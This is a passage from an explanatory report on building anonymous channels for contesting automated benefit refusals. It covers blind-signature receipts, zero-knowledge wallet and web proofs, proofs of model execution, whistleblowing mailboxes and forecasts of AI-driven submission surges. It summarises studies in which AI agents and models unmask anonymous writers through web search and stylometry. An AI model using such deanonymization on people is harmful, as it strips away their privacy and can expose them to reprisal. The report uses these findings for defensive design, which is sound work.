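Privacy Pass was designed for cases such as a visitor solving a puzzle to show they are not a bot, but when the agency signs Marta's receipt, it knows exactly who she is. The IETF's architecture describes checks that identify the user as "not appropriate" where one organisation performs the check, signs the token and later accepts it. Such an organisation can compare the times and internet addresses at both ends. If Marta's receipt came back from her home internet address an hour after she read the refusal, the agency could link it to her without breaking the signature. Waiting helps, as does using a service that hides her internet address, but having someone other than the agency run the channel is probably the stronger protection.

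The contest channel should also accept tokens made before the visit. RFC 9577 lets a website either accept these or require a token made for that particular visit, but requiring a new one would make Marta's phone contact the agency just as she filed her contest.

Companies already sell products that use this cryptography. Persona, which checks people's identities for other businesses, documents blind RSA tokens for its customers. It strongly discourages them from programming the method from scratch, because a mistake could break the privacy guarantee without anyone noticing.

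### Separate keys for the month or the reason

A plain receipt shows only that it is valid, but the channel may also need to know roughly when the agency refused the person, for example if people have three months to contest. The agency can sign receipts with a different key each month, so a receipt that passes the check with the March key must come from a March refusal. Once the deadline for contesting March refusals has passed, the channel stops accepting the March key and deletes the March serial numbers.

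Keys can encode the reason for the refusal or the office in the same way, but every additional key divides the people among whom Marta can hide. With 200,000 refusals spread evenly over the year:

| What the key encodes | Number of keys | Average crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 200,000 |
| Month | 12 | 16,667 |
| Month and one of 10 reasons | 120 | 1,667 |
| Month, reason and one of 50 offices | 6,000 | 33 |

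In the IETF's architecture, *N* keys carry log₂ *N* bits of information about the holder, so doubling the number of keys halves the average number of people who share a key. The 120 keys carry about 6.9 bits, and identifying one person among 200,000 takes 17.6 bits.

Marta has to tell the reviewer why she was refused, so a key for the reason reveals nothing extra. It also stops people from claiming a different reason to get into a shorter queue. A key for the office would reveal something the reviewer doesn't need to know.

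Separate keys also complicate the application, because the phone must blind its number for a particular key before anyone knows the month of the decision or the reason for it. The phone could send one blinded number for every key that might apply, and the agency would sign only the right one. Three possible months and ten reasons would require 30 numbers, which take up less than eight kilobytes. The IETF draft standard *Issuance Protocols Public Metadata* (2026) describes an alternative called partially blind RSA, in which the two sides attach visible information they have agreed on, such as the month, to a token. This avoids managing many keys, but it shrinks the group of people a token could belong to just as much as separate keys do.

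### Marked, lost, missing and stolen receipts

A dishonest agency could sign Marta's receipt with a key it uses for nobody else, then recognize the receipt as hers when it arrives. To guard against this, Privacy Pass issuers publish their keys in a directory, and the user's device checks its token against the published key. The agency could still show Marta's phone a different directory from everyone else's, so phones need to compare the directory they receive with a copy from another source, perhaps the ombudsman. If the agency had a fixed timetable of twelve keys a year, an extra key would be easy to notice.

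To prevent a smaller leak, Celi and colleagues have the device send only the last eight bits of the key's identifier when it requests a token, so that the issuer cannot use the full identifier to single anyone out. Denis and colleagues describe another attack, in which the signer uses a deliberately faulty key to learn about serial numbers that are easy to guess. Serial numbers made of 32 random bytes are too hard to guess for this attack to work.

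These measures protect Marta only if the app on her phone works as described. If the agency supplies the app, the "random" serial number could secretly encode her case number. Denis and colleagues give a similar example, in which software hides the user's internet address in a supposedly random part of the signature. Using an app with published code from someone other than the agency would reduce this risk.

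If Marta loses her phone, and her receipt with it, the agency can't look up her serial number, because it never saw it. It also can't cancel the old receipt before issuing a new one, so anyone who falsely reported a loss would get a second contest. One solution is for the phone to compute both the serial number and the disguise from a recovery phrase that Marta keeps on paper. The agency stores the blinded number and its signature, which don't reveal the serial number, and sends them again on request. Her new phone then rebuilds the same receipt, which the channel will still accept only once. If Marta has also lost the recovery phrase, she has to contest under her own name.

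Some people will never get a signed receipt because nobody tells them about the decision, as when an employer's software discards applications without notifying the applicants. More generally, the decision-maker issues the receipts people need to complain about it, and could choose to issue fewer. One alternative is for it to give everyone a receipt when they apply, which becomes valid if no decision arrives within, say, eight weeks. At Marta's agency, all 1,000,000 applicants would then get a receipt, though most have nothing to contest, so the channel would need another way to reject contests from people whose applications had succeeded. In any case, an ordinary channel has to stay open for people who give their names.

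A plain token isn't tied to its owner, so anyone who steals or buys a receipt can use it. If someone copied Marta's receipt and used it first, the channel would reject hers. To prevent this, her phone can create a pair of keys, use a fingerprint of the public key as the receipt's serial number, and sign the contest with the private key. A copied receipt then can't be used without the private key. Marta can also use that key to show the payment desk that the successful contest was hers.

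This doesn't stop her from selling the receipt and the key together. The IETF's architecture describes a version of this as a "hoarding attack", in which many users collect tokens and pass them to one person. At Marta's agency, 190,000 refused applicants a year don't contest and might accept a few euros for a receipt they don't plan to use. An attacker who paid €5 per receipt could use up the agency's spare capacity of 2,000 contests for €10,000. Someone who wants the benefit money has little reason to buy receipts, because the payment desk pays only the person named in the file.

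The IETF document suggests comparing where tokens are issued with where they are used. If refusals over income made up 10% of all refusals but 90% of contests, somebody might be buying up those receipts. But a software fault that counts wages twice would produce the same pattern.

A charity that files contests for 800 clients also collects their receipts, which show that the contests concern 800 real refusals. The receipts are also some evidence that the clients agreed to the filings, since each client handed one over. However, a firm that charges per filing could obtain receipts through a contract that its clients don't read.

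### Evidence from a digital wallet

With a receipt, Marta's contest reaches a reviewer, but she still has to show what she earns, preferably without sending her bank statements.

A digital identity wallet is a phone app that holds signed statements from organisations such as employers or public authorities. Some wallets offer *selective disclosure*, which lets the holder show parts of a statement and hide the rest. If the tax authority gave Marta a signed statement with her name, address, employers and monthly wages, she could show the reviewer only her March wages.

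Even with the name hidden, the signature on such a statement can identify its holder. The signature is a unique number, which *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (Babel and Sedlmeir, 2023) describes as a "super cookie" that tracks the holder wherever they show it. The tax authority could recognise the signature on Marta's statement and tell the benefits agency whose it was. When Babel and Sedlmeir wrote, more than 300 researchers and civil society groups had signed an open letter that criticised, among other things, the lack of mandatory protection against such tracking in the planned EU wallet.

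The remedy is to hide the signature too. Marta's phone would prove, in zero knowledge, that it holds a statement signed by the tax authority and that the wages in it are below the limit. *ZKlaims* (Schanzenbach, Kilian and colleagues, 2019) describes an early prototype that took about 2.4 seconds on a laptop to prove facts about up to five items, and under 10 milliseconds to check the proof. It hid the items but still showed the verifier the issuer's signature, so an issuer that kept a copy of the signature could presumably have recognised it. Babel and Sedlmeir built a more general system and found it fast enough for mobile phones.

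In Marta's case, proving that her income is below the limit might do little to settle the dispute, because the agency's record shows the opposite. She would do better with a second signed statement, in which the agency lists the income items its software counted. If the agency's list includes one wage twice and the tax authority's includes it once, the reviewer can see the error without knowing her name.

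Such proofs show only what the tax authority or the agency signed, so the reviewer has to trust that it was correct. A proof about wages also doesn't show that the wages belong to the person with the receipt. A neighbour with lower wages could lend Marta a wage statement, and with this design the payment desk would notice only at the end. Designers could prevent this by putting the same hidden secret in the receipt and the wage statement and having the phone prove that the two match, but a plain blind RSA receipt doesn't support such a proof.

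### Evidence from a web page

Many organisations will never issue wallet statements, but most have a website where customers can log in. Marta can see her wages arrive on her bank's website. A screenshot proves little, because anyone can edit one.

A recording of the encrypted connection is no better, because Marta's browser and the bank's server protect the page with the same secret session key. Anyone with that key can encrypt a fake page that looks like a real one. DECO, a protocol that the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes, solves this by bringing in a third party while the connection is set up. Marta and the third party perform the browser's part together, and neither holds the whole key, so Marta cannot forge the bank's messages. TLSNotary, from the Ethereum Foundation, implements the same idea.

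*VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a method in which a third party, called a notary, helps run the connection without seeing the page. The notary then signs a commitment to the whole exchange, a short value that fixes the contents without revealing them. Marta can later disclose only the parts she chooses, such as three lines that show her wages, and the reviewer checks them against the notary's signature.

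DECO also has a proxy mode, in which the third party passes the encrypted traffic along and keeps a copy. Marta then proves something about what the copy contains. This works only if she can't interfere with the traffic between the proxy and the bank. According to the survey, both modes are better suited to fairly simple statements, such as someone's age or credit status. The survey also warns that the industry's name for these products, "zkTLS", can mislead, because some of them rely on secure hardware and use no zero-knowledge proof.

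The method could also help people whose decision-maker refuses to issue receipts. If the agency's website displays "application refused" when Marta logs in, she can prove it without the agency's cooperation. But a web proof has no serial number, and she could make a new one every day. To enforce one contest per refusal, the channel would need something on the page that stays the same, such as her case number. An ombudsman could keep that number confidential from the agency, which could use it to find her name at once.

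A web proof shows that a particular server sent particular text, but not that the text is true or that Marta was the person logged in. The reviewer also has to trust the notary, because a notary who conspired with Marta could combine the two halves of the key and forge any page. If the ombudsman acted as notary, the reviewer wouldn't have to trust any additional party, but the ombudsman would learn which bank Marta uses and perhaps her internet address.

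### Proofs that a particular model made the decision

The methods so far concern facts that Marta can supply, but only the decision-maker can show how it reached its decision. A lender might tell an auditor that it uses one model but use another, or alter a score by hand and blame the software.

A proof of model execution addresses this. The lender publishes a commitment to its model but keeps the model secret. With each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced this output from this applicant's data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) that a model may pass a cryptographic audit for accuracy or fairness and still behave badly in use, so proof that the lender used the audited model doesn't show that the model behaves well.

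Such a proof also doesn't show that the input was right. If a clerk entered Marta's wage twice before the software ran, the agency could still give her a valid proof that the model had correctly processed the wrong income. The proof would help her mainly by committing the agency to the figures it used.

The main practical obstacle has been the time needed to produce a proof, which varies greatly with the size of the model. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into pieces that a computer can process at the same time. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and an input of 64 tokens (roughly, short words or parts of words), it cut the proving time from 147.7 to 30.6 seconds on a machine with 192 processor cores. The model produces its answer in 0.09 seconds on the same machine, so the proof still takes over 300 times as long.

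For larger language models, *Sable* (2026) reports a proving time of 92 seconds for an input of about 4,000 tokens, but its proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, and a lender would need zero-knowledge proofs to keep its model secret. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), an older system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handles a 70-billion-parameter model by proving only a random sample of its layers, so an error in the other layers could go unnoticed.

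Credit and benefits software is usually much smaller than this. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) used real US mortgage applications and a model that took four facts about each applicant, and produced a proof for each batch of 1,024 applications in under four seconds. However, these proofs cover the difference in approval rates between groups, not individual decisions.

| What the proof covers | Time to produce it | Source |
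|---|---|---|
| A fairness statistic for 1,024 mortgage applications | Under 4 seconds | Uddin and colleagues |
| The output of an image classifier (three models) | 10 to 37 seconds | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| The output of GPT-2, 64 tokens | 30.6 seconds | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| The output of a language model, about 4,000 tokens, not zero-knowledge | 92 seconds | *Sable* |
| The output of a 13-billion-parameter language model, 2,048 tokens | Just under 15 minutes | *Toward Web 4.0* |

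Times from different teams are hard to compare. *NanoZK* (2026) lists a reported time of 21.8 seconds for zkGPT with 32 processor threads. Sanjaya and colleagues, who improved on zkGPT, measured 146.9 seconds for the original system with the same number of threads, on their own machine and perhaps with a different input.

Even so, speed may not rule out these proofs for an agency like Marta's. At 30.6 seconds each, proofs for all 200,000 refusals would take one 192-core machine about 71 days a year. Proofs for only the 10,000 contested refusals would take about 85 hours, but Marta would have to ask for hers, which would reveal to the agency that she was contesting, so it would be better to send a proof with every refusal.

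Software support is a more immediate problem. Many lenders use XGBoost, a method that combines large numbers of decision trees. Uddin and colleagues found that EZKL, a widely used proving tool, could not handle an XGBoost model without custom work. *ZKBoost* (2026) shows how a lender can prove that it trained an XGBoost model on the data it claims to have used, but this proof does not cover the decision about any individual applicant. Proofs for the largest AI models are further off. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked at four vendors, found none that sold proofs of this kind, and estimated that the cost for such models is orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable.

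The lender can instead run the model on secure hardware, a protected part of a processor that signs a statement about the program it ran. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that this is faster and simpler today, but it requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken such protections before.

A reviewer with access to the archived software can run Marta's case again and look at the result, so they need neither method. For a small model, this takes a fraction of a second. Cryptographic proofs are more useful when the decision-maker won't let an outside reviewer see the model.

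## Sending the contest and receiving the answer without being traced

Marta now has a receipt proving that the agency refused her and a signed record of her wages, neither of which shows her name. She still has to send them, and her device, the time she sends them and her wording can each identify her. She also has to get an answer without giving an address. Suppose an ombudsman runs the channel, so the agency never sees her connection.

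### Address, time and files

Every website Marta visits receives her internet address, which her provider can match to a household. Tor hides the address by passing her connection through several relays. Newsrooms receive documents from anonymous sources through SecureDrop, which accepts visitors only over Tor. Anyone monitoring a network can detect the use of Tor, sometimes long afterwards from logs, so SecureDrop's *Before You Submit* tells sources to stay off home and work networks. For sensitive leaks, it suggests buying a computer with cash and using it in a busy café.

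Few people would do this over a benefit, and Marta probably needn't, since she is hiding from caseworkers, not an intelligence service. If the ombudsman's server stores no IP addresses, the agency can't obtain hers from it. Contesters who don't trust the ombudsman could use Tor. GlobaLeaks, free reporting software for organisations, can run without storing addresses and also supports Tor. Its *Threat model* calls a Tor user "anonymous" and someone using an ordinary browser "confidential", and the software shows people which applies to them. Marta should still avoid the wifi at work.

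Tor also has limits, because someone who watches both ends of a connection may be able to match the traffic. The Tor Project discusses an estimate that the chance of an observer seeing both ends is (*c*/*n*)², where *c*/*n* is the share of the network the observer can see. An observer who saw 5 per cent of the network would see both ends of one connection in 400. The project warns that the estimate doesn't properly account for attackers who interfere with connections instead of only watching them.

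The time of a contest can identify Marta if the agency knows when she opened her refusal online. The ombudsman can pass contests to reviewers once a day, in random order and with the times removed. With 10,000 contests a year, each would arrive among about 40 others.

Files also contain hidden details. A photo of a payslip may include the place where Marta took it, and a PDF may name its author. GlobaLeaks keeps this metadata by default because it may be evidence, and advises recipients to print a document before sharing it outside. The intake desk could keep the original and give the reviewer a copy without the metadata, then consult the original only if someone suspects a forgery.

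### Distinctive facts and writing style

Even a clean copy contains facts that could identify its sender, and language models have made it easier to trace people this way. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their real identities. They summarised each person's posts, removed names and links, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67 per cent), and nine in ten of the names it gave were right. It also identified 9 of 33 scientists from redacted interviews, though the researchers could not fully verify those matches.

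Each attempt to identify a forum user cost $1 to $4, so trying all 10,000 contests at Marta's agency might cost $10,000 to $40,000. The success rate would probably be lower than it was for the forum users because, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, people who link their forum account to their real name are easier to find than most. A cleaner may also have left little on the web. The bigger danger for Marta is still someone who can search the agency's database.

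AI models can identify people by their writing style without searching the web. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. The main test used 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, whose authorship had never been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of them. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving the model the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers raised the figure from 55 to 76 per cent, although some reviewers weren't on the list.

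An agency also has such a list. If Marta's contest shows the software version and the reason for refusal, about 5,000 refused applicants match it. But the models in this experiment relied on what they had learned about the writers in training. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 76 per cent of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and none of those by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. It would probably not recognise Marta, but might well recognise a journalist or a prolific blogger who had lost a benefit.

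The agency could make up for this with Marta's earlier letters. *I Am No One* (2026), a study of how to disguise writing style, used a language model to describe an author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. It found that five sample texts were enough for a stable and distinctive profile. An agency that has dealt with someone for years may have that many letters from them, which is another reason to keep reviewers out of its files.

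Having a model rewrite a text makes its author harder to identify, but the protection is only partial. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon disguise the style of texts while preserving their meaning, then had two models guess the authors again. For private peer reviews by six researchers, accuracy fell from about 41 to 15 per cent. For Reddit comments, one model's accuracy fell from 16.8 to 10.4 per cent, while accuracy on stories and research papers changed little. The test left out Fable 5.2, the model best at guessing authors, so these figures may overstate the protection. A contest also has to include the facts of the case, which may identify the sender even after rewriting.

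Text that a model writes from scratch reveals less about the person using it. In the same study, the models identified who wrote only 1 to 4 per cent of the public peer reviews that a detector had labelled as AI-generated. If Marta lists her facts and a model drafts the contest, little of her style will remain. The company running the model will see those facts unless the model runs on her phone. Her contest will also read much like a fabricated one, so a channel that rejects machine-written text would penalise people for protecting their anonymity.

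A form that asks for figures and fixed choices instead of a letter can avoid most of the problem. If a case needs an explanation, the app could warn Marta about revealing phrases before she sends it. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a similar tool that guesses who wrote a news article and then recommends changes.

### Three anonymous mailboxes

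Whistleblowing systems solve the problem of the missing return address by having the sender come back for the answer. In SecureDrop, according to *How To Submit* and *After You Submit*, two of its guides for sources, the exchange works like this:

1. The source opens the newsroom's SecureDrop page in Tor Browser, and the site generates a secret codename.
2. The source memorises the codename, sends a message or a file, and logs out.
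3. A journalist reads the message and writes a reply, which waits on the server.
4. The source returns, enters the codename, reads the reply and deletes it.

The journalist never sees the source's codename. The inbox shows each source under a separate two-word pseudonym, with the date the source was last active, according to SecureDrop's *Communicating with Sources*.

The server stores only encrypted messages and a scrambled form of the codename. However, according to SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, written for an early version, the server handles both in readable form while the source is logged in, so an intruder who controlled the server at that moment could read them. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) presents a replacement with end-to-end encryption, so that only the source and the journalists can read the messages. It also hides who is fetching which message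 and doesn't require the source to store anything on their device. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which develops SecureDrop, planned to begin integrating it in 2026.

After a sender submits a report, GlobaLeaks gives them a random 16-digit number, called a receipt, that opens a mailbox. This is unrelated to a decision receipt. According to GlobaLeaks' *Encryption protocol*, the system creates a pair of keys for the sender and encrypts the private key with a secret computed from the receipt. The organisation cannot reissue a lost receipt. Guessing one is impractical, because with 10,000 open reports and 10¹⁶ possible numbers, each guess has a one-in-a-trillion chance of opening any of them.

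The sender can use the receipt to see whether the report is new, opened or closed, and when it will expire. GlobaLeaks' *Reporting* adds that the sender can exchange comments with the recipients, attach new evidence and give a name later.

The European AI Office's whistleblower tool, for people with a professional connection to AI providers, works similarly. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, from the central bank of Latvia, links to the tool on Integrity Line, a commercial platform. EQS Group's *Integrity Line Guide for reporting* (2024) describes the platform's usual steps. The sender ticks a box to stay anonymous, answers the questions, chooses a password and solves a puzzle to show they are not a bot. The system then displays a report code. The sender needs both the code and the password to open the inbox, and nobody can replace either if it is lost. APAB, an Austrian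 authority that uses the same platform, warns that senders stay anonymous only if they enter nothing that identifies them.

The AI Office also commits to confirming receipt within seven working days and saying within fourteen whether the case falls within its powers, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). It promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. At the launch, three members of staff received all the reports and needed the sender's consent to pass on identifying information, according to *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) by AIWI, a whistleblower support organisation that had advised on the tool's policies.

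### From a tip-off to a contest

All three systems receive reports of wrongdoing but don't decide whether the sender should get a benefit. A journalist can ignore a tip, and a regulator can investigate a company without telling the sender much. Under GlobaLeaks' threat model, an anonymous tip-off "MAY" receive a follow-up, whereas a formal report "MUST" receive one and cannot be anonymous.

Marta needs a way to contest the decision anonymously that obliges the reviewer to answer. Her decision receipt proves that she is entitled to an answer, which resolves the usual objection that nobody can tell whether an anonymous sender is. The mailbox would then need four additions to serve as this channel.

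Deadlines must bind the reviewer as well as Marta. The mailbox could show the deadlines from the first day, for example seven working days to acknowledge the contest and three months to decide it. If the reviewer needs more evidence, the request should name the fact in dispute and the kinds of proof that would settle it, so that Marta doesn't send three months of bank statements to prove one wage.

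The answer has to give Marta reasons that she can challenge, such as "the software counted the wage of 14 March once, and these are the items it added". The ombudsman should sign the answer so that she can prove to an outside body what the reviewer decided. She should also keep a copy because she may need it for an appeal, although SecureDrop's advice to delete replies makes sense for someone who fears a search.

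Finally, Marta needs a way to collect the money. GlobaLeaks lets a sender add a name later, but the people handling the report would then see it. As in the two-stage contest, her name should go only to the payment desk, through a separate form.

### Lost codes and unread answers

A lost code can't be recovered in any of the three systems. A contest channel can avoid this problem because Marta's phone already holds the key it used to sign her contest. If the same key opens the mailbox, the recovery phrase that restores her receipt also restores her mail. For people who use printed receipts, the mailbox code could be printed on the receipt. If Marta lives with the person she is hiding from, keeping the recovery phrase or the mailbox code on paper is risky, because anyone who finds it can read her messages and write in her name.

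If she loses everything, she can contest under her own name and give the ombudsman enough detail to find the first contest, which avoids a second review. She may not need to contest again if the agency is already correcting every file with the same error.

Marta may also not see the answer in time. A letter would come to her door, but nobody can tell her that a message is waiting in an anonymous mailbox. Tow Center's *Newsroom Practices* reports that some newsrooms try to move sources quickly to a more convenient encrypted channel, because a source may never return to SecureDrop. If Marta has 30 days to appeal and first checks the mailbox after 40, she will have missed the deadline before reading the decision.

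The appeal period could therefore start when she first opens the answer, with an outer limit of perhaps six months so that cases eventually end. The ombudsman could release answers only on the first Monday of each month, and her phone could remind her to check for one.

Another option is a public list of contest numbers that have a message waiting. Each phone would download the whole list and search it on the device, so the ombudsman wouldn't learn which number was being checked. A list of 10,000 16-digit numbers takes up only about 160 kilobytes. The numbers must differ from the codes that open the mailboxes.

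Automatic deletion can destroy an answer too. GlobaLeaks keeps reports for 90 days by default, to limit what a thief could find. If a channel copied both this setting and the AI Office's three-month period for feedback, it could delete a contest just as the answer arrived. In SecureDrop, a journalist who deletes a conversation also deletes replies that the source hasn't read. A contest channel should start counting down to deletion only after the deadline for appeal has passed.

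### Questions that identify the contester

Reviewers can identify people by asking reasonable questions. The answer to "Which agency placed you with your second employer?" may fit only one person. Questions that are harmless individually can also identify someone when combined, as the details on the form can. If 5,000 people fit Marta's contest, three questions, each with ten equally common answers, would narrow them to about five.

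A single document can reveal who sent it. GlobaLeaks cannot protect someone who submits material that only they possess, and according to its threat model, people who disclose their identity can't undo it.

The ombudsman's intake desk could read each question before it reaches Marta and reject any that the decision doesn't depend on. For the questions that remain, she should be able to offer a substitute for a revealing document, such as a signed wage statement that hides the employer's name. If only the revealing document can answer a question, the intake desk can examine it and tell the reviewer what it proves. The desk then learns who she is, but the reviewer and the agency don't.

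Marta should also be free to refuse to answer a reviewer's question. The reviewer would tell her beforehand how refusing might hurt her case, and if she refused, would decide on the existing evidence. If silence counted as withdrawal, a reviewer could close any difficult case by asking a question the contester couldn't safely answer.

### Corrections that identify the contester

If a reviewer upholds an anonymous contest on Tuesday morning and the agency changes one file that afternoon, anyone who can see both events can tell whose contest it was. The agency can prevent this by *batching* corrections, which means holding them back and making many at once.

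If 3,000 of the agency's contests succeed each year, spread evenly over time and over ten reasons for refusal, the size of the batch depends on the interval:

| Interval | Corrections in a batch | With the same reason | Average extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working day | 12 | About 1 | Half a day |
| Week | 58 | About 6 | 3.5 days |
| Month | 250 | 25 | 15 days |

A daily batch hides almost nothing from someone who knows the reason. A monthly batch gives Marta 24 others to hide among, as long as the reviewer can't see the amounts. Someone who knows her wages could work out what the agency owes her and look for that sum.

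A large batch hides which contest belongs to whom, but if it contains only successful contests, it still reveals that everyone in it contested. To hide that too, the agency has to include other files with the same error, including those of people who never contested. It should also record the same neutral reason in every file, such as "income recalculated".

Marta may not be able to wait the extra time if her rent is due. The payment desk could offer to pay her at once and explain that an immediate payment is easier to link to her contest.

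## Estimating how many contests will arrive and how long they take

If Marta can contest a refusal from her phone without giving her name, so can many people who would never have filled in the old form. Before opening the channel, the agency should estimate how many of them will use it.

### The capacity condition

Patent offices, courts and scientific journals have a similar problem, since anyone can send them documents and a human has to answer for the result. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for proper review in such places as

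*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

*V* is the number of submissions in a period, *L* is the reviewer time each one needs at the required depth, and *C* is the *review capacity*, the reviewer time available in that period. Marta's agency receives 10,000 contests a year, or 5 per cent of refusals. At 1.5 hours each, they need 15,000 hours of review, and the agency has a capacity of 18,000. The work would exceed capacity if contests rose above 12,000 a year, or 6 per cent of refusals, or if each of the current 10,000 took more than 18 minutes longer.

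An agency that receives more contests than it can review has to let the queue grow, leave some contests unread or read all of them less carefully. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. An overloaded benefits reviewer might instead reject too many contests, because the quickest way to deal with one is to let the software's decision stand.

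Naito calls the condition a hypothesis and hasn't calibrated it on any real institution. The multiplication is hardly in doubt, but the required depth is uncertain. Unless the agency measures error rates, it can't know whether an hour would be enough instead of an hour and a half.

Timing the parts of a review separately would help. Naito distinguishes *triage* (working out whether a passage is a fact, an inference or an opinion, and so how to assess it) from judging the content and from responding. A form that asks for monthly wages needs much less triage than a ten-page letter, but both require the reviewer to write reasons that Marta can challenge.

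### What officials report about AI-written submissions

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) provide the broadest evidence on how AI is changing *V* and *L* in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They used language models to search 12 countries for public services under strain because people were using AI to deal with them, and one of the researchers checked the results. The search produced 2,288 candidate services. To count as a case, a service needed a plausible way for AI to make submissions easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI.

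Only 84 cases, from 11 jurisdictions, passed screening. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only people outside government did in the other 26. The number of submissions rose in 60 per cent of the cases, submissions became longer or more complex in 90 per cent, and both happened in half. In nearly nine in ten cases, people used a language model to write the text and handled the rest of the process themselves.

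Most cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith. Exceptions included people in Brazil who tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. A few cases were organised campaigns, including mass challenges to voter registrations in the United States.

The study does not show whether AI caused any of these surges or how common they are. Schmitz and colleagues looked only for services with a problem, so their percentages describe the 84 cases, not public services in general. Only 25 of the cases have yearly volume figures, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT was released in 2022. Officials also have to guess who used AI. One Welsh council reported an increase in the "likely use" of AI in complaints about social services (Lewis, 2026, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*).

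The 90 per cent figure may partly reflect what officials can notice. A clerk can often recognise a machine-written letter, but an AI-assisted answer in a short form field looks like anyone else's. An agency that uses a structured form might see contests increase without being able to tell why.

The German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, come closest to Marta's situation. Schmitz and colleagues report that some of these courts attribute a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. Some of the letters were more than 4,000 pages long. People now respond more often when an authority denies them something valuable, though there is no evidence that their chances of winning have improved. With the same rise, Marta's agency would receive 15,500 contests, which would take 23,250 hours of work.

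In Britain, complaints seem to have grown faster in length than in number, at least in some places. An organisation of local government lawyers says most complaints are now ten times as long as they used to be, and the longest it knows of runs to about 200 pages, according to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *The Guardian*. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, only 5 per cent more than its previous peak. But caseloads have doubled in some MPs' offices.

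A complaint ten times as long probably doesn't take ten times as long to review, because much of it is repetition. But Britain's information regulator says these requests can also contain irrelevant or invented material, which makes it hard to see what the person wants. At Marta's agency, 18 minutes spent looking for the point would use up the spare hours. Ireland's data protection regulator has started asking people to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*).

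Schmitz and colleagues think the strain on services has been moderate so far and an acute collapse is unlikely. They expect the greatest near-term risk where a successful submission is worth money and complicated paperwork has until now kept demand down. Contests over refused benefits fit that description fairly well.

### Comments filed in other people's names

The best-known case of mass impersonation is older than today's language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

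Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* attributes about 8.5 million of the fake comments to a campaign funded by the broadband industry and another 7.7 million to a 19-year-old college student. The industry had hired marketing firms to attract real supporters with gift cards and prize draws. Instead, the campaign used real people's names and personal details without their knowledge, according to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* quotes the attorney general's account of a comment supporting the repeal that was submitted in the name of Kenneth Langsam seven years after he died.

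The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million. A charity that paid a contractor for each contest filed could end up in the same position as the broadband companies, with its clients' names on contests they had never seen.

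One student accounted for about a third of the submissions the FCC received, so the number of submissions may be a poor guide to how many people sent them. The FCC could not have predicted this from earlier years' figures. The agency handling contests therefore needs a separate estimate for attacks, based on how many contests one person could get into the queue. That number is practically unlimited if a made-up name is enough to file, but if every contest needs a decision receipt, it is limited to the number of receipts an attacker can collect or buy.

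Schneier (2021), a security expert, wrote that investigators caught the 2017 fraud because it was relatively crude, and warned that AI would make genuine-seeming comments possible on the same scale. An agency that estimated its share of fabricated contests by looking for copied sentences would now probably get far too low a figure.

### How many people contest, and how many win

To forecast honest demand, the agency can start with how often people contest other automated decisions. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, bans accounts that break its rules and lets their owners appeal. The first two rows below come from figures Anthropic (2026) published in January, and the third comes from figures it published in July (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages are calculated from those figures.

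| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans increased almost eightfold, but the share that was appealed hardly changed. If the same holds for benefits, an agency whose software starts refusing twice as many people should expect about twice as many contests. The share of bans appealed is approximate because some appeals concern bans from the previous half-year.

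The 3.5 per cent rate may not carry over to benefits, because someone who loses a chatbot account can often use another chatbot, whereas Marta can't apply to another benefits agency. Her agency's own rate of 5 per cent is a better guide, as long as contesting a decision doesn't become easier or harder.

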